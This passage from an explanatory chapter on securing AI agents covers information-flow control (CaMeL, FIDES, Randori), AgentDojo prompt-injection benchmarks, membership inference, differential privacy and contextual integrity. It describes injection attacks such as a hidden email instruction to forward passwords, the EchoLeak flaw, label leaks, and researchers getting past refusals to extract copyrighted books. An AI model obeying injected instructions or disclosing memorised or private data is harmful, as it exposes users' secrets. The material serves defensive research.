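Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is the result these rules are meant to achieve. Secret inputs must make no difference to what a public observer sees. Let $P(l,h)$ be the public output of a program with public input $l$ and secret input $h$. The program satisfies noninterference if

$$P(l,h_1) = P(l,h_2) \quad \text{for all } l, h_1, h_2.$$

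Suppose a bank balance is secret, and anyone can see the final value of `rich` in this program:

```python
rich = False
if balance > 10000: rich = True
```

The program fails the test because it gives `False` for a balance of £500 and `True` for one of £20,000. The value of the balance decides which line runs, even though no line copies it. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

A program that tracks labels can easily miss such a flow. It might mark `rich` as secret only when the second line changes it. With a balance of £500, that line changes nothing, so `rich` keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is at most £10,000. Trackers can also label harmless values secret. Subtracting the balance from itself always gives zero, which reveals nothing, but an ordinary tracker labels the result secret.

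The same definition works for integrity, where untrusted inputs must make no difference to trusted outputs. Language models choose tokens at random, so the definition must also compare distributions of outputs. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a version in which a secret may affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else the observer sees. They prove that the total variation distance between the output distributions for two secrets is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another, the distance is at most 0.03.

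### How one web page taints a whole conversation

A tracker can follow each variable in an ordinary program because the variables are separate, but a language model computes every token from all the tokens before it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that, for now, anyone labelling the model's output must assume it carries the labels of everything the model read.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant whether a hotel booking fits the programme on a conference website. The assistant reads the booking in the user's private inbox, which for simplicity counts as trusted, and then the web page, which is public but untrusted. The label of its answer is

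$$(\text{trusted}, \text{secret}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{public}) = (\text{untrusted}, \text{secret}).$$

The assistant can show the answer to the user. It can't send the answer to the conference organiser, because the answer is secret, and it can't use the answer to change the booking, because the answer is untrusted. These restrictions apply even if the answer is just "yes". Both texts stay in the context window, so the restrictions also last for the rest of the conversation, which researchers call label explosion.

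Costa and colleagues gave a basic agent running GPT-4o a single label for its whole context and blocked any action that the label didn't permit. The share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. The share of travel tasks didn't fall, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no secret left the system.

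More precise labels would reduce the damage. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests either removing or altering an input to measure how the agent's actions change, or studying the model's internals, but regards both approaches as open research. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists newer systems that estimate whether untrusted sources influenced the details of a sensitive tool call. An estimate of influence is weaker than a guarantee because an attacker can look for inputs whose influence it misses.

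### Two models instead of one

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed a way to avoid the mixing altogether. His two-model pattern works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, makes the plan and calls tools. It never sees untrusted text.
2. When a tool returns untrusted text, ordinary code stores the text in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name.
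3. If the task requires reading the text, the privileged model passes the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into another variable.
4. When the privileged model calls a tool, ordinary code replaces the variable names with their contents.

For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The privileged model can arrange this without reading the emails or the summary. If one of the emails contains a hostile instruction, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only write a bad summary. In Biba's terms, the privileged model keeps its trusted level because it never reads anything below that level.

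### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, turns the plan into a program. Suppose the user types, "Find out from the Leeds organiser's latest email when registration closes, and tell Priya." The privileged model might write something like this (a simplified illustration):

```python
msg = latest_email(sender="Leeds organiser")
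date = ask_quarantined("When does registration close?", msg.body)
send_email(to="Priya", body=date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the message and records where the body came from and who may read it. Under a simple policy, the permitted readers are the sender and the recipients.
2. It gives the body to the quarantined model, which returns "14 May". The date inherits the body's label.
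3. Before sending anything, it checks that the choice of Priya came from the user's request and that she may read the date.
4. If the organiser also sent the original email to Priya, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks it unless the user approves.

Suppose the organiser's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. The privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, and none of its three lines forwards passwords. The attacker can change the contents of `date` but can't add a line to the program.

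Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this design assumes tools with clear meanings, such as `send_email`, rather than clicks on a screen.

Writing the plan beforehand doesn't always keep untrusted text from influencing decisions. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. With the policy checks off, an attacker's instruction in the file succeeded. The program was trusted, but untrusted data determined which tools it called, so the labels were still necessary.

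### Letting the planner see a little

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner can see an email's trusted timestamp while the body stays hidden. The planner may open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and it can no longer take some actions.

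FIDES enforces two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision and its details come from a trusted context, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Developers can relax these policies for particular tools, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

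1. The assistant fetches the emails and stores their untrusted text in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, allowing only "yes" or "no".
3. It looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is "yes", it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It creates the calendar entry from that variable.

The planner has now read only one bit of untrusted data. A choice among eight answers would carry three bits. A policy can allow such small amounts on the grounds that the word "yes" is too short to contain a persuasive instruction. An attacker can still get a false meeting into the calendar by requesting one.

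FIDES's formal guarantee about secrets is weaker than noninterference. It limits direct copying but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions, so the two-line program about the balance would pass. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive for agents because it would practically forbid using any tool that writes public data after another tool had read a secret.

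### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, is also the standard benchmark for information-flow systems. Its four settings contain user tasks such as paying a bill or finding an appointment. Each attack plants text in data the agent will read, meant to make it pursue the attacker's goal. Programs then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's.

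Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. These are their results with GPT-4o. The task figures are from runs without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
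| Basic, policy checks on | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack figures leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. With policy checks on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average. The gap was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, which was better at handling variables. The tested version of FIDES didn't restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers, so these results provide no evidence about that feature.

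The zeros also depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. The result is good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are correct.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Garby and colleagues got much worse results from CaMeL on the banking tasks alone. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with policy checks off and 18 with them on.

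The two findings don't necessarily conflict. In Costa and colleagues' classification, 43.8% of banking tasks need a plan that depends on data the agent reads, compared with 5% of office tasks. The 48 runs also cover only 16 different tasks, so the estimate of 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in a small programming language with machine-checked proofs of noninterference. Its enforcement is always on, yet Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

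Part of this success comes from an exception called endorsement, which relabels chosen untrusted data as trusted. The planning model decides what to endorse before it sees any outside data. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement on a task that asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, which the attacker had replaced.

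Garby and colleagues also separated the benefit of planning first from that of labels. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, so a plan made beforehand would generally stop it without labels. A high AgentDojo score is therefore only partly evidence for information-flow control.

### The adaptive test of June 2026

All these results come from attacks that existed before the defences. Model-based defences had looked just as good against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks against them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of a defence that works outside the model, but they tested only Progent, the system from the previous section in which a language model proposes permissions and ordinary code enforces them. They say that CaMeL and FIDES have not yet been independently tested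 this way.

Their attack targeted the part of Progent that relies on a model. It disguised the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step, in the hope that the policy-writing model would permit it. They ran the test three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks in each of three settings:

| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
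| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its polite disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. No office attack succeeded even without a defence, because the small model mostly ignored instructions hidden in what it was summarising. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, or attacks automatically optimised against the model.

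Progent also reduced the share of completed tasks by about 18 percentage points and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same approach, and the study has not been peer-reviewed. It is a small piece of evidence that such defences are harder to defeat than detectors, and the researchers claim no more than that.

### False content in a permitted field

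If the labels, policy and enforcement are all correct, untrusted data can't make the agent take an action that the policy reserves for trusted decisions. It can still change the content of an action the policy allows. In the CaMeL example, a hostile email could make the quarantined model return "14 June" instead of "14 May", and Priya would miss the deadline. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

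A stricter policy could require every detail of an action to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant couldn't tell Priya anything it had read in the organiser's email. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks that only change text.

### Leaks around the labels

The CaMeL paper demonstrated two ways to leak information past CaMeL, one using errors that an attacker could trigger. Garby and colleagues later found others. CaMeL makes a variable's label more restrictive only on the branch that the program takes, the same mistake as in the earlier two-line program. It also runs its retry loop outside the part that tracks labels. If a policy blocks an attempt whenever a balance is above some amount, whether the attempt fails reveals one bit. Twenty such attempts would be enough to find a balance of up to £1 million to the nearest pound.

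An attacker can't easily use these leaks, because the privileged model writes the program and would have to include the lines that cause them. A third flaw seems more likely to matter in ordinary use, because agents often build messages by inserting values into longer text. When a program inserted an untrusted value this way, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. CaMeL with its checks on still blocked every attack in the completed reruns, so the benchmark didn't expose the flaw.

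A computer-checked proof would have ruled out this sort of bug, which is the main argument for Garby and colleagues' approach. Their proof doesn't cover wrong labels, and it assumes that tool developers added the right checks.

### Who decides the labels

Every guarantee depends on the initial label for each piece of data. These systems normally treat whatever the user types as trusted, which is wrong if the user pastes in text from a hostile web page. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating such data as untrusted would be safer, but then every forgotten label would block legitimate work.

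CaMeL and FIDES also rely on a trusted planning model, which they protect from outsiders, so their test results don't show what would happen if the planner itself pursued a harmful goal. Garby and colleagues' theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that a plan without endorsements couldn't get past the checks in the tools even if an attacker completely controlled the planning model.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted data

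Some tasks, such as filling in the conference organiser's form, require untrusted data to determine what happens next. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in the area is working out which of these tasks can be secured. Garby and colleagues report another research group's finding that many AgentDojo tasks involve information flows that no secure policy would allow.

The usual solution is to ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action. The agent could read the email and then ask for approval ten times, or it could ask the user once to endorse the email and then do all ten jobs. Endorsement is much less tiring, but the user has to notice anything hostile in the email before the agent acts on it.

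Kolluri and colleagues also think earlier studies exaggerated how much information-flow control hinders agents. Those studies compared a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended agent that could act without limit. Many products already ask the user before consequential actions, so good labels can reduce the number of questions. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in harmless runs and assumed that a person would grant them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would spot an attack.

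Prudentia has no matching option to release secret data in bulk. Kolluri and colleagues considered one but decided that each disclosure should need its own approval, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

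## Privacy when a model can repeat, infer and disclose

Labels can keep data out of the wrong places only if somebody has decided which places are wrong. Privacy research on predictive models mostly avoided that decision by focusing on the training data. Researchers asked whether an outsider with access to a model could tell that a particular record was in its training set, and whether they could reconstruct it. Both questions still apply to generative AI, but a system that writes text can also repeat its training data, help people infer facts it was never given, and disclose private files it has permission to read.

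### Was this record in the training set?

Membership inference means working out that a record was in a model's training set. For the bank's loan classifier, this would reveal that someone once took out a loan. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a worse example, a clinical model, where it could reveal that a person has a disease.

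*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original membership inference attack, by Shokri and colleagues, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. The attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the record and some without it, then checks which group the target's outputs resemble more. This works because models tend to fit their training examples too closely. The signal weakens as developers train larger models on more data and show them each example fewer times.

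Researchers test these attacks by mixing training records ("members") with other records and using the attack to score each one. A common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The test is fair only if the two groups don't differ in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular test that failed this condition. Its members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members were articles from after 2023. A simple classifier that counted words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

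Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from models whose developers had published the training data, its order and copies of the model from partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the text a model had already trained on and the text it was about to train on came from the same distribution. On five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues add that an attack that requires much more computation, because it trains many reference models, has succeeded elsewhere.

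A failed attack doesn't prove that a document left no trace in the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace directly by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The original model had seen the same data in the same order without these insertions, so it served as a control.

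Training on a new document once raised, on average, the probability the model assigned to it. A simple attack that used the original model for comparison had an AUC of 0.767, but at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, it identified only 3.8% of the documents that had been in the training data. If an auditor checked 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, the attack would correctly identify about four and wrongly flag 99. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document identified 31.4%, but no real attacker would have such a perfect comparison model. Attacks without a comparison model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

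Combining documents makes it much easier to detect that a model trained on a collection. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. A newspaper might therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive, even if it could not show this for any single article. It would need similar articles that the developer had not used and a closely matched comparison model. When the only comparison model was the public version of OLMo from before the final stage, 87 pairs were needed.

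Repetition also helps the attack. When Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The attack began to catch most members, with a 1% false alarm rate, somewhere between four and eight copies. These results come from one small model and a late stage of training. Each inserted document also began where the model's input window began, which makes detection easier. Still, someone whose details appear once in a huge corpus seems much harder to detect than someone whose details appear on ten websites.

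### Repeating the training text

The loan classifier returns only a number, so an attacker has to reconstruct a training record indirectly, but a language model can print the record itself. Brown and colleagues cite an attack on GPT-2 that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. They also cite an attack on models trained on de-identified clinical notes, in which more than 4% of the generated sentences containing a patient's name also contained one of that patient's real conditions.

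Results from open models may not apply to commercial ones, which refuse some requests and use filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more until it refused, reached the end or hit a set limit on requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get past refusals. They measured how much of the real book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

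The best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one. They also mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily.

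These results are compatible with the weak membership tests, because those tests used ordinary documents that a model had seen about once, whereas a training corpus probably contains many copies of and quotations from a famous novel. We therefore can't infer much from the book results about how often a model would repeat a private letter. But they do show that refusals and filters can fail to stop a model from disclosing memorised text, which is a good reason to limit what it memorises.

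### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits memorisation during training. A randomised training algorithm $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

*Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021) calls two such datasets neighbours. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely one record can make any result. $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break this limit, and developers set it close to zero. If both are 0, the record makes no difference. If $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, the record can multiply a result's probability by at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

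The inequality also limits membership inference. Let $S$ be all the models for which an attacker would answer "yes, this record was in the training set". The probability of a "yes" when the record was present is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of a "yes" when it was absent, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and 1% false alarms, an attacker can identify a member at most about 7.4% of the time, regardless of method or computing power.

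Developers usually achieve this by changing how they train the model. At each training step, the software calculates how each example would change the model's parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds the changes together and adds random noise to the total. The size limit prevents any single example from changing the model much, and the noise hides most of that example's effect.

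The guarantee covers one record. If a secret appears in $k$ records, removing it takes $k$ changes to the dataset, and each change can multiply an output's probability by $e^\varepsilon$, so the limit for the secret is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the limit rises from about 7.4 for one record to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for ten. That limit is practically worthless, because an output with a probability of one in 400 million without the secret in the data could be certain with it. This is a worst case, and Brown and colleagues accept that models trained this way often leak less than the formula permits. But a worst-case guarantee is the main reason to choose differential privacy over less demanding methods.

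### Where does a secret begin and end?

In a hospital database with one row per patient, protecting a row protects a patient. Brown and colleagues argue that language has no such natural boundary around a person's information. In one example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks who will have the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's messages leaves the secret in Bob's reply, and deleting their whole conversation leaves it in Bob's conversation with Charlie.

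A developer can choose to protect a larger unit than a single example. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) protected everything a user had written and reported no significant loss of accuracy when the dataset was large enough. This works well for a search history, which only one person writes, but it doesn't protect Alice from Bob, or an Enron employee's wife, whose social security number appeared in her husband's work email.

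Information can be private even when many people have written about it. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that some 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing anything. If a model had been trained on their emails, the secret would have appeared throughout its training data, so the formal protection would have been weakest for information that the journalists were working hard to hide.

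Removing private details before training has the same problem. Software can find a social security number written as digits, but may miss one written out in words. It is even less likely to detect that a question about custody reveals a divorce. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train general models only on text that people meant to make public, and adapt them to private text only for the user who owns it. This would avoid most of the difficulty, but they admit that such text is hard to identify. Much of the web is publicly accessible but was not written for everyone, and some of it was posted to violate somebody's privacy.

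### VaultGemma

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. They argue that adding it only at a later stage would create a false sense of security, because the model might already have memorised private details. Google chose a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit of protection, and the guarantee for each sequence is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

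These sequences don't correspond to people or even to documents. The software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Under the general rule for groups, a short document with seven copies has a limit of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4. An analysis of this training run might give a lower figure, but the published guarantee doesn't include one.

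The protection clearly reduced performance. The table shows scores on easy science questions (ARC-E), choosing a plausible continuation of a scene (HellaSwag) and trivia (TriviaQA).

| Model | Differential privacy | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | yes | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | no | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | no | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and data rather than from privacy. The low trivia score is still to be expected, because noise that hides a private fact mentioned in a few documents also hides a public fact mentioned equally rarely.

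In return, the model didn't appear to memorise anything. Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy repeated some passages. The test detects copied wording, so it could miss a secret the model reveals in other words.

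VaultGemma shows that developers can put a real limit on memorisation, at least in a small model. This doesn't refute Brown and colleagues, who don't dispute the mathematics but object to calling the result privacy. A guarantee about 1,024-token sequences is hard to translate into a guarantee for a particular person.

### Harmless answers that add up

Differential privacy also permits disclosure by inference, which many people would find more disturbing. Suppose a company's chatbot must not discuss employees' health, and it tells anyone who asks that Tom works from home every third Thursday and Friday, that a colleague has taken over his travel until June, and that he has asked for a desk near the lift. Each answer is harmless, but together they suggest that Tom is having medical treatment. The language model could draw the same conclusion itself, even if it never saw Tom's records in training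 and every training record were perfectly protected, because it can learn what such a pattern usually means from text about other people.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, provide a theory for this kind of leak. They distinguish two sorts of attacker by what counts as success. A security adversary succeeds when the model produces a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. An inferential adversary succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden conclusion, even if every output was permitted. If the attacker believes the conclusion with probability $p_0$ before the conversation and $p_1$ after it, the leakage is

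$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

If an attacker's confidence that Tom is ill rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln 9 \approx 1.98$. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% multiplies the probability by the same factor, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still thinks the conclusion is very unlikely. If several conclusions are forbidden, the total leakage is the sum of the leakage for each.

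To be safe against such an attacker, a supplier has to limit the expected leakage over all the questions the attacker might ask. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$ (a different quantity from the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy), then $k$ answers leak at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. They also give a simple method that meets the limit for each answer. The system returns the model's real reply with probability

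$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{worst-case leakage of one reply}},\ 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty reply.

Suppose one reply could leak 2 units and the supplier allows 0.5 in total. If the attacker can ask only one question, the system can answer a quarter of the time. If the attacker can ask ten and the extra term is zero, the limit is 0.05 per question, so the system can answer one time in 40. The same restriction applies to an innocent colleague who wants to arrange a meeting with Tom, and makes the chatbot nearly useless to that colleague.

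A better method might refuse less often, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method meeting the limit loses some usefulness. The limit leaves room for useful answers when honest users and the attacker want quite different facts. Tom's working days are useful to both, so it leaves very little room here.

The theory is more convincing as a description of the problem than as a product design. To apply it, the supplier would need a list of forbidden conclusions and some idea of what every possible attacker already believes. An attacker can also start a new conversation, so the system can't rely on remembering earlier questions. The paper's experiments used multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, not personal information. In them, combining several answers could reveal more than a standard jailbreak. This supports the general point but doesn't show how often chatbots expose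 people like Tom.

Privacy researchers once hoped to protect people by deleting names from datasets, until others showed that a combination of ordinary attributes could still identify a person. Differential privacy was a response to that failure, and Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in how developers think about model outputs.

### An assistant with private files

The email assistant can reveal secrets more directly, because it can open the mailbox. None of the protections for training data applies here, because the private text enters through the context window after training. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks that recover information from a model's internals, on the grounds that connecting a model to tools doesn't fundamentally worsen them. The survey concentrates on access to sensitive data, which an agent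 can leak through tool outputs and logs as well as through its replies. An agent that keeps memories between sessions can also leak what a user told it weeks earlier.

Sometimes an attacker causes the leak. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker expose sensitive data by sending a specially written email. The user didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Limits on permissions and information flows are meant to counter attacks like this.

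An assistant can also disclose too much when everybody is honest. Suppose a user has told her doctor by email, "The scan found a tumour, and treatment starts on Monday." She then asks the assistant to move Monday's meeting with her manager. The assistant looks for the reason, finds the email and tells the manager that the user is starting treatment for a tumour, perhaps because giving a reason is polite. It had permission to read the email and to write to the manager. A label listing who may read the email would have blocked the message, but only if someone had already worked out that the manager didn't belong on the list.

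### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. It holds that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from, so privacy is not the same as secrecy. Brown and colleagues summarise the theory as describing a flow of information by five features, any of which can change whether the flow is acceptable. One of these is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent.

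| Feature | Referral by the doctor | Message from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the doctor | the email assistant |
| Recipient | a cancer specialist | the manager |
| Subject | the patient | the patient |
| Information type | diagnosis and treatment date | diagnosis and treatment date |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, for her care | without her consent, to explain an absence |

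Both messages use the same words about the same patient, so a filter that looks only for medical terms can't tell them apart. It must either block both, which would delay her treatment, or allow both, which would reveal her medical information to her manager. If she had asked the assistant to explain the situation to her manager, the second message would be proper, and only the last row would change.

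Contextual integrity also explains why public information can still be private. Brown and colleagues mention a developer who put his name, address and phone number on GitHub. A model trained on the page later reproduced them. He had published these details for people who wanted to discuss his software, but a model might give them to anyone in any conversation. In another of their examples, a counsellor on a crisis line may tell the emergency services, but not other people, about a caller who is in danger. Crisis Text Line used its conversations to help a company train models for customer service. The people in those conversations would not have expected this use, even with their names removed.

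### Testing a model against norms

A researcher could test whether an assistant follows such norms by changing one of the five features and keeping the other four fixed. An assistant that sends the diagnosis to both the specialist and the manager is ignoring the recipient. One that sends it to neither avoids an improper disclosure but fails to inform the specialist. The test should therefore count failures to share as well as improper disclosures. The AgentSandbox results described earlier count only successful attacks and completed tasks, so they don't show how often an assistant would tell a manager too much when there is no attacker.

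The older evidence is discouraging but indirect. Brown and colleagues cite several studies of how chatbots respond to subjects such as sexual harassment and suicidal thoughts. In one, by Nobles and colleagues, most replies were inappropriate, ranging from a request to repeat the question to harmful advice. Those chatbots are at least four years old and far less capable than current assistants. The studies also measured only whether the replies suited the situation, so they don't show whether the chatbots passed on secrets.

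A more capable model may recognise a setting better, but the text often doesn't contain the facts that determine whether disclosure is appropriate. An email from the user's sister asking about the scan looks the same whether the user has already told her family or is hiding the illness from them. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't judge some messages without knowing the people involved and their earlier conversations.

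Norms also change, and people disagree about them. The findings of the Panama Papers investigation became public, but its sources' identities must stay secret indefinitely. Some families expect an adult son to tell his siblings about their mother's diagnosis, and others would consider it a betrayal. A developer who trains a model on the majority's view would impose that view on everyone else, and a norm that most people accept may still be unfair to someone.

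This objection is strongest against a single score for "respecting privacy". It is weaker where a law or contract already sets the norm, as American health-privacy rules do for hospitals, because an organisation can then list the permitted recipients and enforce the list with ordinary code. For the message to the manager, the assistant could leave out the reason for the absence unless the user asks to include it. Leaving it out would do her little harm even if she had been happy to share it, while guessing that she was could cause serious problems.

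## Vulnerabilities, severity scores and threat models

A user whose assistant tells her manager about her tumour might report this to the supplier as a security flaw. Software companies have an established process for handling such reports, based on the idea of a vulnerability. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which keeps the main public catalogue of security flaws, defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy.

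The term "vulnerability" is broad enough to include a language model that follows instructions in a stranger's email. The usual procedure for handling vulnerabilities is harder to apply to such a model, because it depends on engineers being able to find the flaw, trigger it at will and remove it.

### From a bug report to a patch

Suppose a tester finds the SQL injection flaw on the bank's website. She sends the bank the surname that triggers it, and the engineers get the same result on their first try. They find the line of code responsible, score the flaw's severity and replace the line with a prepared statement. They then check that the attack fails, release a new version and close the report.

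Now suppose she finds an email that makes the assistant forward private mail once in every 100 attempts. Engineers who try it 20 times have a $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ chance of seeing nothing, so they may reject her report. If they do reproduce the failure, they won't find a faulty line of code to fix, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights. They can retrain the model, but this may change how it handles other messages. Llama-2, for example, lost most of its usefulness when it was trained to separate instructions from data.

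Checking the repair is slow too. A prepared statement stops SQL injection through any surname, but here the engineers need about 300 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%, and that result covers only one wording of the email.

Many flaws in AI products still fit the old procedure. Moia and colleagues list several CVE entries for software that developers use to build and run language models. They also mention a ChatGPT leak in which a fault in an open-source dependency exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Engineers can find and patch such faults without changing the model.

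### One success in 100 attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

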